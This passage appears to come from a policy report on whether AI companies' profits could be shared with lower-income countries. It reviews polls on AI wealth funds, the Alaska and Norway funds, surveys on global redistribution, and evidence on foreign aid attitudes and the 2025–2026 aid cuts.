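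In a separate national survey, 65% of Americans said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports support of 75% among Democrats, 62% among Republicans and 57% among independents. Most groups preferred a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership and similar measures. Just Capital, a non-profit that studies what Americans want from companies, did not publish the sample size or exact question with these results, so they deserve less weight than Verasight's.

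Neither result shows how many people would still support the policy after hearing the case against it. TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* points out that redistribution polls better in the abstract than in detail. Many Americans own AI shares through their pensions, and issuing as many new shares as already exist would roughly halve the value of each old one. Respondents might answer differently if they heard this, or if they heard critics' warning that companies would invest less or develop AI abroad.

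The polls are even less informative about support for sharing with other countries. Verasight's wording made respondents the owners of the fund, so selfish and generous people could both say yes. In Just Capital's survey, "everyone" could mean everyone in the United States or everyone in the world. The relevant surveys for cross-border transfers are others that name foreign recipients.

### Who defends a national fund

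Alaska's Permanent Fund shows that a wealth fund can last once it starts paying people. The state set it up with oil revenue 50 years ago and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund now holds $91 billion, according to Schena (2026). The dividend was $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, and the state has set it at $1,200 for 2026.

Alaskans notice when a payment of this size shrinks, and politicians are careful with it. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters rejected using some of the fund's earnings to pay for state government. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half in 2016 because the state was short of money. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to restore it in full, but the legislature still pays less than the old formula would give. Recipients have had enough political influence to keep the dividend in place, but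 not enough to prevent cuts when the state is short of money.

Norway's oil fund has lasted without paying citizens directly. It invests abroad, and each year the government may spend roughly the fund's expected long-run return, about 3% of its value, through the ordinary budget. Norwegians benefit through public services and lower taxes, so nearly every voter has some reason to protect the fund.

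In both places the people who benefit can also vote out the politicians in charge. Alaskans lose the dividend if they move permanently to another state. Foreigners can't vote, and any money for them would reduce what voters receive. If Congress sent a tenth of Sanders's proposed payout abroad, each American would get about $100 a year less. For the example company, a tenth of the fund's $20 billion would be $2 billion, more than three times what lower-income countries would collect by taxing their share of its residual profit at 20%. It would cost each American about $6.

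Norway faced a version of this choice after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. High gas prices brought the country an enormous windfall, which some economists and politicians wanted to give to Ukraine. The government declined to set the money aside for Ukraine but greatly increased its aid through the budget. A country with a wealth fund can therefore be generous to foreigners, but the aid still depends on a political decision that its voters can reverse.

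Alaska's and Norway's funds are imperfect precedents for an AI fund. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, points out that they invested revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled (reported in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Sanders's fund would take shares that already belong to others. The companies and shareholders who oppose it know what they would lose, while the people who would defend its payments won't have received any until after the law has passed.

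A national AI fund could make it harder to share AI rents with other countries later. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public ownership ties the public interest to corporate profits and valuations. Americans who received a yearly AI payment would have a personal reason to oppose any foreign tax that reduced it.

### Profits that already cross borders

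Some AI profit already belongs to people outside the United States, because they own shares in American companies. The US Treasury's survey for June 2024 put foreign portfolio holdings of American shares at about $17 trillion, a little under a fifth of the total. Investors in the United Kingdom, Canada, the Cayman Islands and Luxembourg held more than $1 trillion each. Investment funds often register in the Cayman Islands and Luxembourg, so many of the real owners of those shares live elsewhere. The survey covers all American shares, so the foreign-owned portion of any one AI company may be higher or lower.

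If foreigners owned 18% of the example company, their share of its $40 billion profit would be $7.2 billion. That is 12 times the $600 million that lower-income countries would collect from the 20% tax, and it requires no new law or treaty. But the money goes to those who already have wealth to invest. Norway's fund owned about 1.3% of NVIDIA in 2025. A stake of that size corresponds to almost $3 billion of NVIDIA's recent annual profit, or more than $500 for each Norwegian, although NVIDIA does not pay out all its profit as dividends.

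Other governments have bought into AI developers directly, with state-owned investors from Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates putting money into Anthropic. These rich countries had capital to invest, and the benefits will go to their own citizens, as they do in Alaska. Anthropic's 2025 paper also describes an "AI Bond", proposed by Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy, which would invest in the AI supply chain and spread the returns across the United Kingdom.

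### Buying shares for poorer countries

A poorer country could do the same, or several could pool their money in a global fund like the one Clare and colleagues mention. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in NVIDIA and, since November, in Anthropic. OpenAI is still private, so a fund would need an invitation to invest or a willing seller. American security reviews of foreign investment mainly concern stakes that give the investor control, a board seat or access to sensitive technology, and a small holding of listed shares gives none of these. Buying listed shares would therefore need no vote in Congress or change in tax rules.

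A fund with 1% of the example company would receive $400 million a year if the company paid out its entire $40 billion profit. If the company paid out a quarter and reinvested the rest, the fund would receive $100 million, and any further gain would depend on whether the reinvested money raised the share price. The United States normally withholds 30% of dividends paid to foreigners, which would reduce the $400 million to $280 million, but it exempts most such income when a foreign government is the investor.

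The fund would first have to pay for the shares, and the cost depends on how optimistic other investors are:

| Company's value as a multiple of its profit | Company's value | Cost of a 1% stake | Yearly return if all profit is paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $600 billion | $6 billion | 6.7% |
| 25 | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 4% |
| 40 | $1.6 trillion | $16 billion | 2.5% |

A government that borrowed $10 billion at 8% to buy AI shares would owe $800 million a year in interest and, at current profits, receive at most $400 million in dividends. It would make money only if profits grew a great deal. Ten billion dollars is also more than the government of Malawi spends in a year, and a finance minister would struggle to explain why it should go into American technology shares instead of clinics. The minister would probably lose the job if the share price then halved.

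A more basic problem with buying at the market price is that it already includes the large rents that investors expect the company to earn. A buyer can expect a normal return for the risk, and will do better only if profits turn out higher than investors had predicted. Most of the expected rent has already gone to the founders, employees and early investors, whose shares rose in value. Sanders's fund would capture part of that rent because it would pay nothing for its shares. A fund for poorer countries could do so only if somebody gave it shares, perhaps one of the AI founders who have pledged most of their wealth to charity.

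Buying shares still makes sense as insurance. If a country earns much of its foreign income from call centres and AI replaces them, AI companies' profits should rise, and a shareholding would make up for some of the lost income. A modest holding spread across many companies would be better insurance than 1% of one company, since nobody knows which firms or which part of the supply chain will earn the profits.

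Timor-Leste, one of the poorer countries in Asia, already has a similar fund. It has invested part of its petroleum fund, worth around $18 billion, in shares of companies in richer countries, including the United States. This is much further along than the American proposals, because the investments exist and their returns help pay for the government's budget. Timor-Leste had oil money to invest, but most poor countries would need a donor to supply the capital, and a government that would not send them AI profits may be no more willing to buy them AI shares.

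Even a country that could pay for AI shares itself would need the US government's tolerance to keep them. The United States can freeze foreign assets, as it did with about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves after the Taliban took power in 2021. It can also change the rules for all shareholders. If Congress passed Sanders's bill after a poorer country had paid $10 billion for 1% of the example company, the country's stake would fall to 0.5% and its largest possible dividend would fall from $400 million to $200 million. The other $200 million would go to the American fund.

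## Surveys on redistribution between countries

Unlike the American polls on AI funds, some surveys measure support for sending money abroad, mostly through climate policy or taxes on the very rich. They find majorities in favour in nearly every rich country, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely governments propose such transfers.

### A climate scheme with a stated cost

The most closely studied proposal is the Global Climate Scheme, which would cap the world's carbon emissions, auction permits to polluting companies and divide the revenue equally among all adults on Earth. Fabre (2023) puts the payment at $30 a month, which would lift about 700 million people out of extreme poverty. People who cause more emissions than average would lose money. The typical American would pay $115 a month in higher prices and get $30 back, a net loss of $85.

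*Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) draws on two rounds of surveys. In 2021 and 2022, 40,680 respondents in 20 countries answered questions about global policies in general. In 2023, 8,000 respondents in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom received a detailed description of the scheme and were told what a typical person in their country would lose. They then answered questions that checked their understanding, with prizes for correct answers. On a yes-or-no question, 76% of Europeans and 54% of Americans supported the scheme.

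Almost the same proportions, 73% and 56%, supported a tax on top incomes in their own country to fund cash transfers to its citizens. Respondents were therefore about as willing to support a policy that would cost the typical person money as one that would benefit that person. However, the American majority for the scheme is thin and very partisan, with support from 74% of those who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and 26% of those who voted for Donald Trump.

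People are probably less likely to support a policy when the survey question states its cost. In the earlier survey, 64% of people in high-income countries supported a global carbon budget divided among countries, but the question didn't specify who would pay. Support was 28 percentage points lower for a global carbon tax that would fund equal payments to everyone, and that question described the price rises. A carbon budget divided equally per person could have the same effect on incomes as the tax. But people may also dislike taxes more than limits on pollution, so the stated cost may not explain the whole difference.

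### Testing whether people mean it

Some people who oppose the Global Climate Scheme might say they support it to look generous. Fabre and colleagues checked for this with a list experiment, which lets respondents keep their view of any single policy private. Respondents saw a short list of policies, such as phasing out coal, and said only how many they supported. A randomly chosen group saw a list that also included the scheme, so any difference in the average count between the groups is due to support for the scheme.

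In the United States, adding the scheme raised the average count by 0.524, which implies that about 52% of people privately supported it, close to the 54% who said they did when asked directly. In Europe the figures were 72% and 76%. Neither gap is statistically significant, but the method isn't very precise. The American result is compatible with people exaggerating their support by several points, enough to eliminate the 54% majority.

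The researchers also asked respondents whether they would sign a petition for the scheme, and said they would report the result to the national leader's office. Willingness to sign was almost the same as support for the scheme in the United States and 7 points lower in Europe, at 69%. These answers are weaker evidence of commitment than signatures on a real petition, since they were anonymous and nobody had to sign anything.

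A conjoint experiment comes closer to a real political choice. Respondents choose between packages of randomly combined policies, which shows how much each policy affects their choices. For example, one candidate's platform might combine better health care, a ban on new petrol cars and the Global Climate Scheme, while the other offers a different mix. If respondents choose platforms with the scheme more often than platforms without it, the scheme must be attracting them, because the other policies in each platform were selected at random.

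In Germany, France and the United Kingdom, including the scheme in a platform made people 9 to 13 percentage points more likely to choose it. In Spain and the United States, the effect was between 1 and 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The American version left out Republicans. A global tax on millionaires did better, adding at least 9 points everywhere except Spain. The most popular policies, all improvements to public services, added 15 to 18 points in most countries.

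Fabre and colleagues also tested a contest between a progressive and a conservative candidate, varying only the progressive's position on the scheme. Endorsing the scheme didn't significantly reduce the progressive's support in any of the five countries, and raised it by 11 points in France. This version included American Republicans, so it is better evidence about a general election, though it still doesn't account for how the other side would respond.

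To gauge that response, the researchers showed part of a sample of 2,000 Americans three arguments for the scheme and six against before asking for their view. Support was 11 points lower than among people who had not seen the list. Asking people to list their own pros and cons lowered support by 7 points. About half of Americans still supported the scheme in every version, but an 11-point drop from 54% would leave it without a majority.

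A real campaign could reduce support more than the survey's list of nine arguments did, because it would repeat the message for months and attach a party to it, as happened on a small scale when pollsters named Sanders as the sponsor of his AI fund. However, the list also reduced support for the purely national redistribution scheme by 7 points, even though none of the arguments were about that scheme. Some people may have confused the two schemes or become more pessimistic about policies in general.

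### Eleven rich countries in 2025

For *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, Fabre (2025) surveyed 12,001 people in the United States, Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and seven European countries. He reports both "support", the share of all respondents who favour a policy, and "acceptance", the share in favour after excluding people who say they are indifferent. Acceptance is therefore usually higher. In the United States, 61% of respondents supported a minimum tax on billionaires, roughly 18% opposed it and the rest were indifferent, so acceptance was 77% (61 out of 79).

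| Policy | All eleven countries: support | All eleven countries: acceptance | United States: support | United States: acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% minimum tax on billionaires' wealth | 63% | 81% | 61% | 77% |
| Global minimum tax on company profits raised to 35%, with revenue divided by sales | 49% | 68% | 46% | 66% |
| 2% tax on wealth above $1 million, with 30% of revenue for low-income countries, if all other countries take part | – | 74% | – | 67% |
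| The same wealth tax, if only some other countries take part | – | 68% | – | 64% |
| Global Climate Scheme | – | 55% | – | 49% |

Respondents could answer only yes or no to the last three questions, and Fabre reports the share who said yes as acceptance.

The billionaire tax is the most popular policy in the table but the least relevant to sharing money across borders. The economist Gabriel Zucman designed it for willing countries to collect themselves, and a government that adopted it could spend all the money at home. The wealth tax is better evidence, because respondents were told that 30% of the revenue would go to low-income countries. When some large economies stay out, acceptance falls by only 6 points across the eleven countries and 3 in the United States. This is encouraging for proposals that rely on a coalition of willing countries, such as the token tax.

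The company tax is the closest of these policies to a tax on AI profits. Governments have agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15% in each country where they operate, and Fabre asked about raising the rate to 35% and dividing the revenue according to where companies make their sales. If the example company now pays 15% on its $40 billion profit, the increase would raise another $8 billion. Lower-income countries, with 10% of sales, would get $800 million, and the United States $4 billion. An American could support the idea just for the American share.

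Fabre ran a conjoint experiment at the start of the survey, before respondents could guess the survey's subject, in every country except Russia and Saudi Arabia. Adding an international tax on millionaires, with 30% of the revenue for health and education in low-income countries, to a political programme made people 4 points more likely to choose it. Adding a promise to cut development aid made them 4 points less likely to choose it. These effects are respectable, given that the average policy in the experiment changed the choice by about 6 points in one direction or the other.

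These figures are averages over nine countries, and most of the national samples were too small to confirm an effect. In the registry entry for *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (2025), Fabre estimated that his main American and European analyses could reliably detect effects of at least about 6 or 7 points. The experiment therefore can't establish a 4-point gain among American voters, though one is possible.

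Respondents also divided the revenue from a hypothetical wealth tax among five uses. On average they gave 17.5% to education, health care and renewable energy in low-income countries, slightly less than an equal split of 20%. Only 13% gave nothing to this use. Americans gave it 17%, after reading that the tax would raise $514 billion a year in the United States and $1 billion in all low-income countries combined. Taken literally, their answers would send about $87 billion a year to low-income countries. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that cash transfers of $304 billion a year could reduce extreme poverty to 1% of the world's population, so the American contribution alone would cover more than a quarter of that.

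Taking this result literally would be unwise. In a second version, Fabre drew the five uses at random from a longer list, so some people saw several foreign causes and others saw one or none. The average amount for each foreign cause stayed about the same however many appeared, so people who saw two sent roughly twice as much abroad as people who saw one. They seem to have given something to every reasonable cause they saw, and few can have had a fixed idea of how much money should go abroad.

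### Underestimating other people's support

Fabre offered a $100 prize for guessing how many people supported the Global Climate Scheme. The median respondent's guess for their own country was 16 percentage points too low. People outside the United States underestimated American support by 22 points. In Japan and the European countries, a majority supported the scheme, but most people believed it lacked majority support.

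In pluralistic ignorance, many people privately hold a view but keep quiet about it because each assumes that it is unpopular. Politicians may also underestimate public support for global redistribution, which could help explain why so few of them campaign on it. If so, publishing the true level of support might encourage some to do so.

This explanation works better for Europe than for the United States. The median American underestimated support for the scheme among Americans, guessing 40% when the true figure was 49%, but was right that it lacked a majority. An American politician who learned the true figure would still have good reason to be careful, especially in a state where many people voted for Trump.

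### What people have said about AI

No representative survey appears to have asked people in rich countries whether they would share AI wealth with foreigners. Surveys about AI ask about inequality at home, or AI's effects on other countries without mentioning transfers. For example, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation, asks respondents whether incomes in their own country should be more equal.

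Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a representative survey of 3,488 American adults in June. It found that 51% expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, 7% expect it to narrow the gap, and a quarter are unsure. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to expect a wider gap, by 60% to 45%. Expecting a wider gap does not necessarily mean being willing to pay to close it, however. The survey also found that 43% of Americans and 54% of Republicans think it is extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Opponents of a foreign tax on American AI companies could easily present the tax as a threat to that lead.

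The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the only large exercise that asked directly about a global AI fund. In this structured dialogue, run with the Windfall Trust, 1,041 people in 64 countries answered questions and voted on one another's ideas. The participants came from an online recruitment service, two-thirds were under 35, and nearly all encountered AI at least once a week. The organisers say it was not a representative poll, so the percentages are best read as a guide to which arguments people find appealing.

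The most common reason for sharing AI's benefits, chosen by 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for the personal data used in training. Europeans in the dialogue chose job losses slightly more often than shared knowledge, by 41% to 39%. Shared knowledge is a reason to include everyone, but a fund that compensates for job losses might spend much of its money in rich countries, where many office workers could lose their jobs to AI.

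Most participants (64%) also said a fund should start in the regions where people are poorest, even if AI had not caused their poverty, and 65% would start where need was greatest, even if that made distribution slower.

Sixty-seven percent of participants wanted a global fund to send cash directly to people, and only 9% wanted it to give grants to governments or improve public services. But when asked what their own community would need if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want the services but don't trust governments to provide them. More than half of the participants distrusted their own government, and corruption was their most common worry about an AI fund.

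In Fabre's representative survey, 51% of respondents, and 56% of Americans, called unconditional transfers to the national government a wrong way to reduce poverty in low-income countries. The most popular option was cash for parents, elderly people and people with disabilities. Unconditional cash for every household was more controversial, and a third of respondents called it a wrong way. A worldwide basic income like the one Yelizarova proposed might therefore be harder to defend to voters in paying countries than payments to people they consider needy.

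The dialogue can't show whether those voters would agree to fund any of this, because its published results concern how to distribute the money and many participants live in countries that would receive it. Evidence on willingness to pay still has to come from climate and wealth taxes, and AI sharing could plausibly be more or less popular than the climate scheme.

Sharing AI profits abroad would probably cost voters less than the climate scheme. Giving away a tenth of the payout from Sanders's fund would cost each American about $100 a year, compared with about $1,000. The money would also come from very profitable companies, whereas the climate scheme would raise petrol prices. But Americans would get less in return, because sharing AI profits would not in itself protect their own climate. When Fabre and colleagues asked people what came to mind about the climate scheme, about a quarter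 of the answers mentioned the environment and only a tenth mentioned poverty. Sharing AI profits would have to appeal mainly to people who care about poverty or fairness.

### Agreement without votes

Fabre concludes that the public is unlikely to resist global redistribution. Critics could reply that it is easy to agree with a proposal no government is about to adopt, and that few people will change their vote over it.

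Fabre tested a version of this objection. If people say yes only because the policy seems remote, support should fall once it looks likely. He told a random half of respondents about real negotiations, including a planned levy on emissions from shipping and talks on a billionaire tax. This made them 7 points more likely to expect large transfers from rich to poor countries within 15 years. They then supported slightly more global policies, by about 1 point. That increase is too small and uncertain to conclude much from, but there was no sign of the fall the objection predicts.

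Some of the evidence that people's support is sincere comes from a $100 lottery, in which Fabre and colleagues asked entrants how much of the prize they would give to someone living in poverty, either in Africa or in their own country. Europeans were about as generous to Africans as to fellow citizens. Americans gave Africans 3 points less, and Trump voters and non-voters accounted for the whole difference. In Fabre's survey, 37% of Americans also said they would be more likely to vote for their party if it joined an international coalition for climate action, taxes on millionaires and poverty reduction, while 18% said they would be less likely.

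That last answer is hard to reconcile with what people say unprompted. Before revealing the subject of the survey, Fabre asked respondents to describe, in their own words, their main concerns, their wishes, an important issue that public debate neglects, or the greatest injustice. Among Americans asked about their concerns, 41% mentioned money or the cost of living, while the share who mentioned global poverty or inequality rounded to zero. Across the eleven countries, about 3% of respondents named global poverty or inequality as the greatest injustice, but almost nobody raised it as a wish or a neglected issue.

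Salience, the importance people attach to an issue, helps determine whether they vote on it. A person can sincerely favour a global wealth tax and still choose a candidate based on rent and grocery prices. Low salience would explain why politicians ignore a policy that most of their voters accept. It would also mean that correcting politicians' beliefs about public opinion might not change much.

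Support can also depend on how visible the costs are. In one version of a question about an international climate scheme, a coloured map showed which countries would gain and lose. Acceptance among Americans was 56% with the colours and 64% without them. People who wrongly thought the scheme would not raise petrol prices were also more likely to accept it. The order of the options could change results by 2 to 14 points, with the largest effects on questions where people had no firm opinion.

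Americans' support for a worldwide tax on the richest 3% of people is the hardest result to believe. Respondents read that the tax would send 8% of American GDP, well over $2 trillion, abroad every year. Of Americans with an opinion, 57% accepted it, although only 45% of all Americans supported it. No democracy has come close to voluntarily giving away such a share of its income. It seems likely that respondents liked the idea of taxing rich people to help poor people and gave little thought to the amount.

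This evidence also depends heavily on one researcher. Fabre led both studies and is treasurer of Global Redistribution Advocates, which he disclosed. He registered his hypotheses in advance and published the data, so others can check the work. Cappelen, Støstad and Tungodden independently found majorities for the billionaire tax in 40 countries.

Together, the surveys are fairly good evidence that European voters would not block a modest transfer, particularly one that rich people or companies paid for. American voters might not block one either, but their support is closer to half, splits along party lines and has fallen in response to mild criticism. The evidence that voters in any rich country would *demand* such a transfer is weak.

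How much this matters depends on what a mechanism requires of voters. For Congress to send American tax revenue abroad, politicians would have to devote time and political capital to something few constituents ask for. If lower-income countries taxed the example company themselves, American voters would only have to tolerate it, and low salience could help because most people would never hear about the $600 million. But the company would know about the tax and could press the American government to retaliate while most voters remained unaware.

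## Foreign aid: what voters say and what governments did

Official development assistance, or aid, is money that governments give to poorer countries, or lend them on easy terms, for their development. Rich countries have sent it for more than 60 years, and they could stop at any time. Aid is therefore a harder test than any survey of whether support for sending money abroad lasts when governments set their budgets.

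### What people believe about aid

Americans typically guess that foreign aid takes up 20% to 25% of the federal budget. *Budgetary Illusions* (Goldberg and Woodworth, 2026) compares decades of polls with actual spending and puts the true share at about 1% or less. Supporters of both parties make this mistake, and so do college graduates, though they typically guess 10% to 15%.

Until 2010 some of these polls also asked what the share should be, and the typical answer was about 10%. That is ten times what the United States spent but no more than half of what people thought it spent, so someone who gave both typical answers thought aid should be cut by at least half.

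People in other donor countries also overestimate aid, but many want more of it. *Foreign Aid Preferences and Perceptions in Donor Countries* (Kaufmann, McGuirk and Vicente, 2019) analyses answers from 89,718 people in 24 countries between 2005 and 2008. On average these countries gave 0.37% of national income in aid. Respondents thought the figure was 2.65% and wanted it to be 3.14%.

To allow for the misperception, Kaufmann and colleagues multiply the level of aid people want by the ratio of actual to perceived aid. They use each country's median answer, but the calculation can be illustrated with the overall averages for wanted aid (3.14% of national income), actual aid (0.37%) and perceived aid (2.65%). The adjusted level is 3.14% × 0.37 ÷ 2.65, or about 0.44% of national income. On this reading, people wanted nearly a fifth more aid than was given, whereas their answers taken literally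 call for about eight times as much.

Governments did not follow these opinions closely. Between 2005 and 2008, the gap between desired and perceived aid shrank from more than one percentage point to almost nothing, while actual aid rose slightly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that lobbying helps explain why governments give less than voters want. People with high incomes prefer less aid, and aid is lower in countries where business managers report more lobbying, though this is only a correlation. An AI company facing a tax to pay for transfers abroad would have a strong motive and plenty of money to lobby against it.

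### What happens when people learn the true figure

In February 2025, as the Trump administration was dismantling the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the health research organisation KFF polled 1,322 American adults. In the poll, 58% said the United States had been spending too much on aid (KFF, 2025). After interviewers told respondents that aid was about 1% of the budget, that share fell to 34%, and the share saying "too little" rose from 11% to 28%.

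Among Republicans, the share saying "too much" fell from 81% to about 50% after they heard the true figure, so about half still objected to the spending even though they now knew it was small. This resistance is fairly new. In 2000, according to Goldberg and Woodworth, Democrats and Republicans who had said "too much" were about equally likely to keep that answer after the correction. By 2025, 62% of such Republicans kept it, compared with 34% of such Democrats.

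KFF asked the same people the question twice and corrected them in between, so some may have changed their answer to avoid looking stubborn. In *Can Information Change Public Support for Aid?*, Wood (2018) avoided this problem by asking each person only once and choosing at random who received extra information. He ran three such experiments in Australia, each with about 1,000 people.

In the first experiment, Wood told one group that just under $1 in every $100 of federal spending went to aid. This made no difference, with 40% of the group saying Australia gave too much, compared with 39% of the others. A chart showing how aid had declined since 1971 had at most a small effect. In the third experiment, he told people that Australia had cut its aid while the United Kingdom had raised its own to 0.7% of national income. Of this group, 28% said Australia gave too much, compared with 40% of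 those told nothing, and 22% said it did not give enough, compared with 14%.

Wood's explanation is that people want their country to meet international standards. If he is right, one donor's generosity makes it easier for others to be generous, and cuts may spread in the same way. Britain can no longer serve as the good example because it has cut aid deeply. In a 2026 UK government statement, its foreign secretary defended the cuts partly by saying that Germany, France and Sweden had made similar choices.

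Voice of the People's *US Spending on Foreign Aid*, a survey also from February 2025, found more support for aid. Respondents learned that aid was about 1% of the budget and cost the median taxpayer about $60 a year. They then read arguments for and against aid and named an appropriate share of the budget. Eighty-four percent chose 1% or more, with Republicans as likely as everyone else to do so. But respondents who thought in whole percentages could only choose less than 1% by answering zero, so the result probably overstates satisfaction with the existing level.

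### Telling people how rich they are

Voters might also oppose transfers because they don't realise how rich they are by world standards. Nair (2018) tested this in the United States in *Misperceptions of Relative Affluence and Support for International Redistribution*, and describes the experiment in *Most Americans vastly underestimate how rich they are* (Good Authority, 2018). About 1,500 people were randomly assigned to three groups. One group only answered questions about aid. The second first guessed the income of the typical person in the world and their own place in the global ranking, and was then told the correct answers. The third made the same guesses but wasn't told the answers.

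On average, respondents guessed that the typical income worldwide was about $20,000 a year, roughly ten times the true figure of $2,100. They typically placed themselves in the top 37% of the world, when most were comfortably in the top 10%. Higher spending on aid had the support of 12% of those who weren't told the true figures and 22% of those who were.

Nair also gave a tenth of the participants a $20 bonus, which they could keep or share with charities. The informed group gave 16% to an international charity and the first group gave 10%, so the facts affected what people did with real money. However, the third group showed about half of these effects without receiving any facts, which suggests that much of the change may have come from prompting people to think about global poverty. Even in the informed group, 78% did not support spending more on aid.

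A German experiment, *Your Place in the World* (Fehr, Mollerstrom and Perez-Truglia, 2022), found no such change. It placed its questions in a long-running household survey whose interviewers visit people at home. An earlier version (2019) reports 1,392 respondents in 2017, of whom 1,167 answered again a year later. Respondents guessed their rank in Germany and in the world, earning €20 for each correct guess. Half then learned their true ranks.

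Germans underestimated their global rank by 15 percentage points on average. Correcting them did not change their support for redistribution between countries or for an international institution to carry it out. The information still affected their guesses a year later, so they had not ignored it. Fehr and colleagues conclude that people compare themselves with their compatriots. Left-leaning respondents who learned that they ranked higher *within Germany* than they had thought became somewhat less supportive of global redistribution.

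The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflicting results. Americans' estimates were less accurate, and Nair also told them the typical person's income, which may be more striking than a rank. Nair asked about aid, a familiar policy, while the German survey used a scale running up to complete equality of incomes. Learning they were rich may also have made some Germans more generous and others more worried about having to pay, so that the reactions cancelled out. Whatever the reason, a campaign that told voters in rich countries how rich they are could not count on winning them over.

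### Why headline support misleads

Polls regularly find that large majorities support aid. *A Mile Wide and an Inch Deep* (Hudson and vanHeerde-Hudson, 2012) traces several of these figures to the questions behind them. A British figure of 72% came from asking how people felt about poverty in poor countries, and an American figure of 79% from asking whether the country should share at least a small portion of its wealth with people in great need. In the European Union, 91% said it was important to help people in poor countries develop. None of these questions mentioned an aid budget, so someone could give the majority answer to all three and still want to cut it.

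In the American survey, 84% agreed that taking care of problems at home was more important than giving aid to foreign countries. Henson and Lindstrom (2013) found a similar division in Britain, where support for cutting aid depended mainly on whether people felt a moral duty to reduce poverty abroad or wanted to address British poverty first.

Voters may still support aid when told what it would cost them. In a 2008 poll that Hudson and vanHeerde-Hudson discuss, 75% of Americans said they would pay $56 a year towards halving hunger and poverty if other countries also paid their share. But, as in Fabre's surveys, respondents did not have to choose between this and other things the government could do with the money.

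A few voters have decided on aid directly. Fehr and colleagues mention a referendum in Zurich in which about 70% backed raising the city's spending on global poverty to up to 1% of its tax revenue. Zurich is rich and the sum was small, but the vote shows that people will sometimes approve a transfer when it is the only thing on the ballot, whereas in a national budget aid competes with hospitals and defence.

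### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most American foreign aid. By early March it had cancelled more than 90% of USAID's contracts and grants, and in July the State Department took over what was left of the agency. Congress had already approved the money, but KFF noted that the administration kept withholding it despite court orders to release it. In July Congress itself cancelled about $8 billion of aid. A transfer that depends on an annual vote can therefore fail even after the vote succeeds, if the president refuses to spend the money.

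In 2025, total aid from the main donors fell by 23.1% after inflation, the largest annual fall on record, according to *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) by the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that keeps the official statistics. The United States accounted for three-quarters of the fall, but 26 of the 34 donors gave less.

| Donor | Aid in 2025 | Change from 2024, after inflation |
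|---|---|---|
| Germany | $29.1 billion | –17.4% |
| United States | $29.0 billion | –56.9% |
| United Kingdom | $17.2 billion | –10.8% |
| Japan | $16.2 billion | –5.6% |
| France | $14.5 billion | –10.9% |
| All 34 donors | $174.3 billion | –23.1% |

Total foreign aid fell by roughly $50 billion. To make up for one year's cuts, lower-income countries would need to collect $600 million a year in tax from each of more than 80 companies like the one in the example.

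The figures also overstate how much reaches poorer countries. Donors spent 13% of the 2025 total on refugees within their own borders, which the rules allow them to count as aid. Governments have been most willing to pay when they saw their own security at stake. Ukraine received $44.9 billion from the donors and EU institutions, much of it in loans, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion.

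The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) projects that aid will fall a further 6.9% in 2026, to its lowest level since 2014, and fall again by 2028. If donor countries kept giving the same share of national income, aid would rise by 1.4% in 2026 because their economies are growing. The OECD calls the cuts policy choices and lists budget deficits and higher defence spending among the pressures behind them. In Malawi, where foreign sources fund about 60% of health spending, the OECD projects that direct health aid from donor governments will halve between 2024 and 2026.

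### Did voters punish the cuts?

In April 2026, more than a year after the American cuts began, 44% of people surveyed by KFF (2026) knew the administration had made major cuts to foreign aid, 14% thought the cuts were minor and 36% said they didn't know enough to answer. Most (59%) thought the administration's changes had harmed health in developing countries. But the share who wanted the United States to play a leading or major role in improving health there had fallen from 50% to 45%, the lowest since KFF began asking in 2016, and support among Democrats had fallen by 11 points.

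Other polls are mixed. AP-NORC's *Few want spending reductions on federal benefit programs* found in June 2025 that 79% of Republicans and 53% of independents still said the government spent too much on assistance to other countries. A year later, a Rockefeller Foundation poll of 2,022 voters found that most supported aid for disaster relief, preventing disease outbreaks and improving security (Citizen Digital's *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign development aid*, 2026). The foundation funds development work, and these are some of the most popular purposes of aid. The polls are compatible if many Americans like what aid does but think it costs too much.

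No government appears to have lost power because it cut aid. Americans voted in midterm elections in November 2026, but so many other issues were at stake that little can be learned about aid from the results. In Britain, the Conservatives cut aid in 2021 and lost office in 2024, but the new Labour government cut it further, so switching to Labour did not protect aid. The clearest political damage was within the Labour government, whose development minister, Anneliese Dodds, resigned in protest (DevelopmentAid's *UK Government radically downsizes its 2025-2026 aid budget*).

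This fits the low salience that Fabre found. Few voters chose candidates based on foreign aid, so governments could keep giving it for decades even though many voters considered it excessive, and could then cut it easily.

### Annual votes and legal targets

If annual budgets make aid vulnerable, a legal commitment might protect it. To cut aid, a government would have to break or repeal the law in public, which could embarrass it and give opponents time to organise. In 1970 the United Nations adopted a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, and Britain wrote the target into law in 2015.

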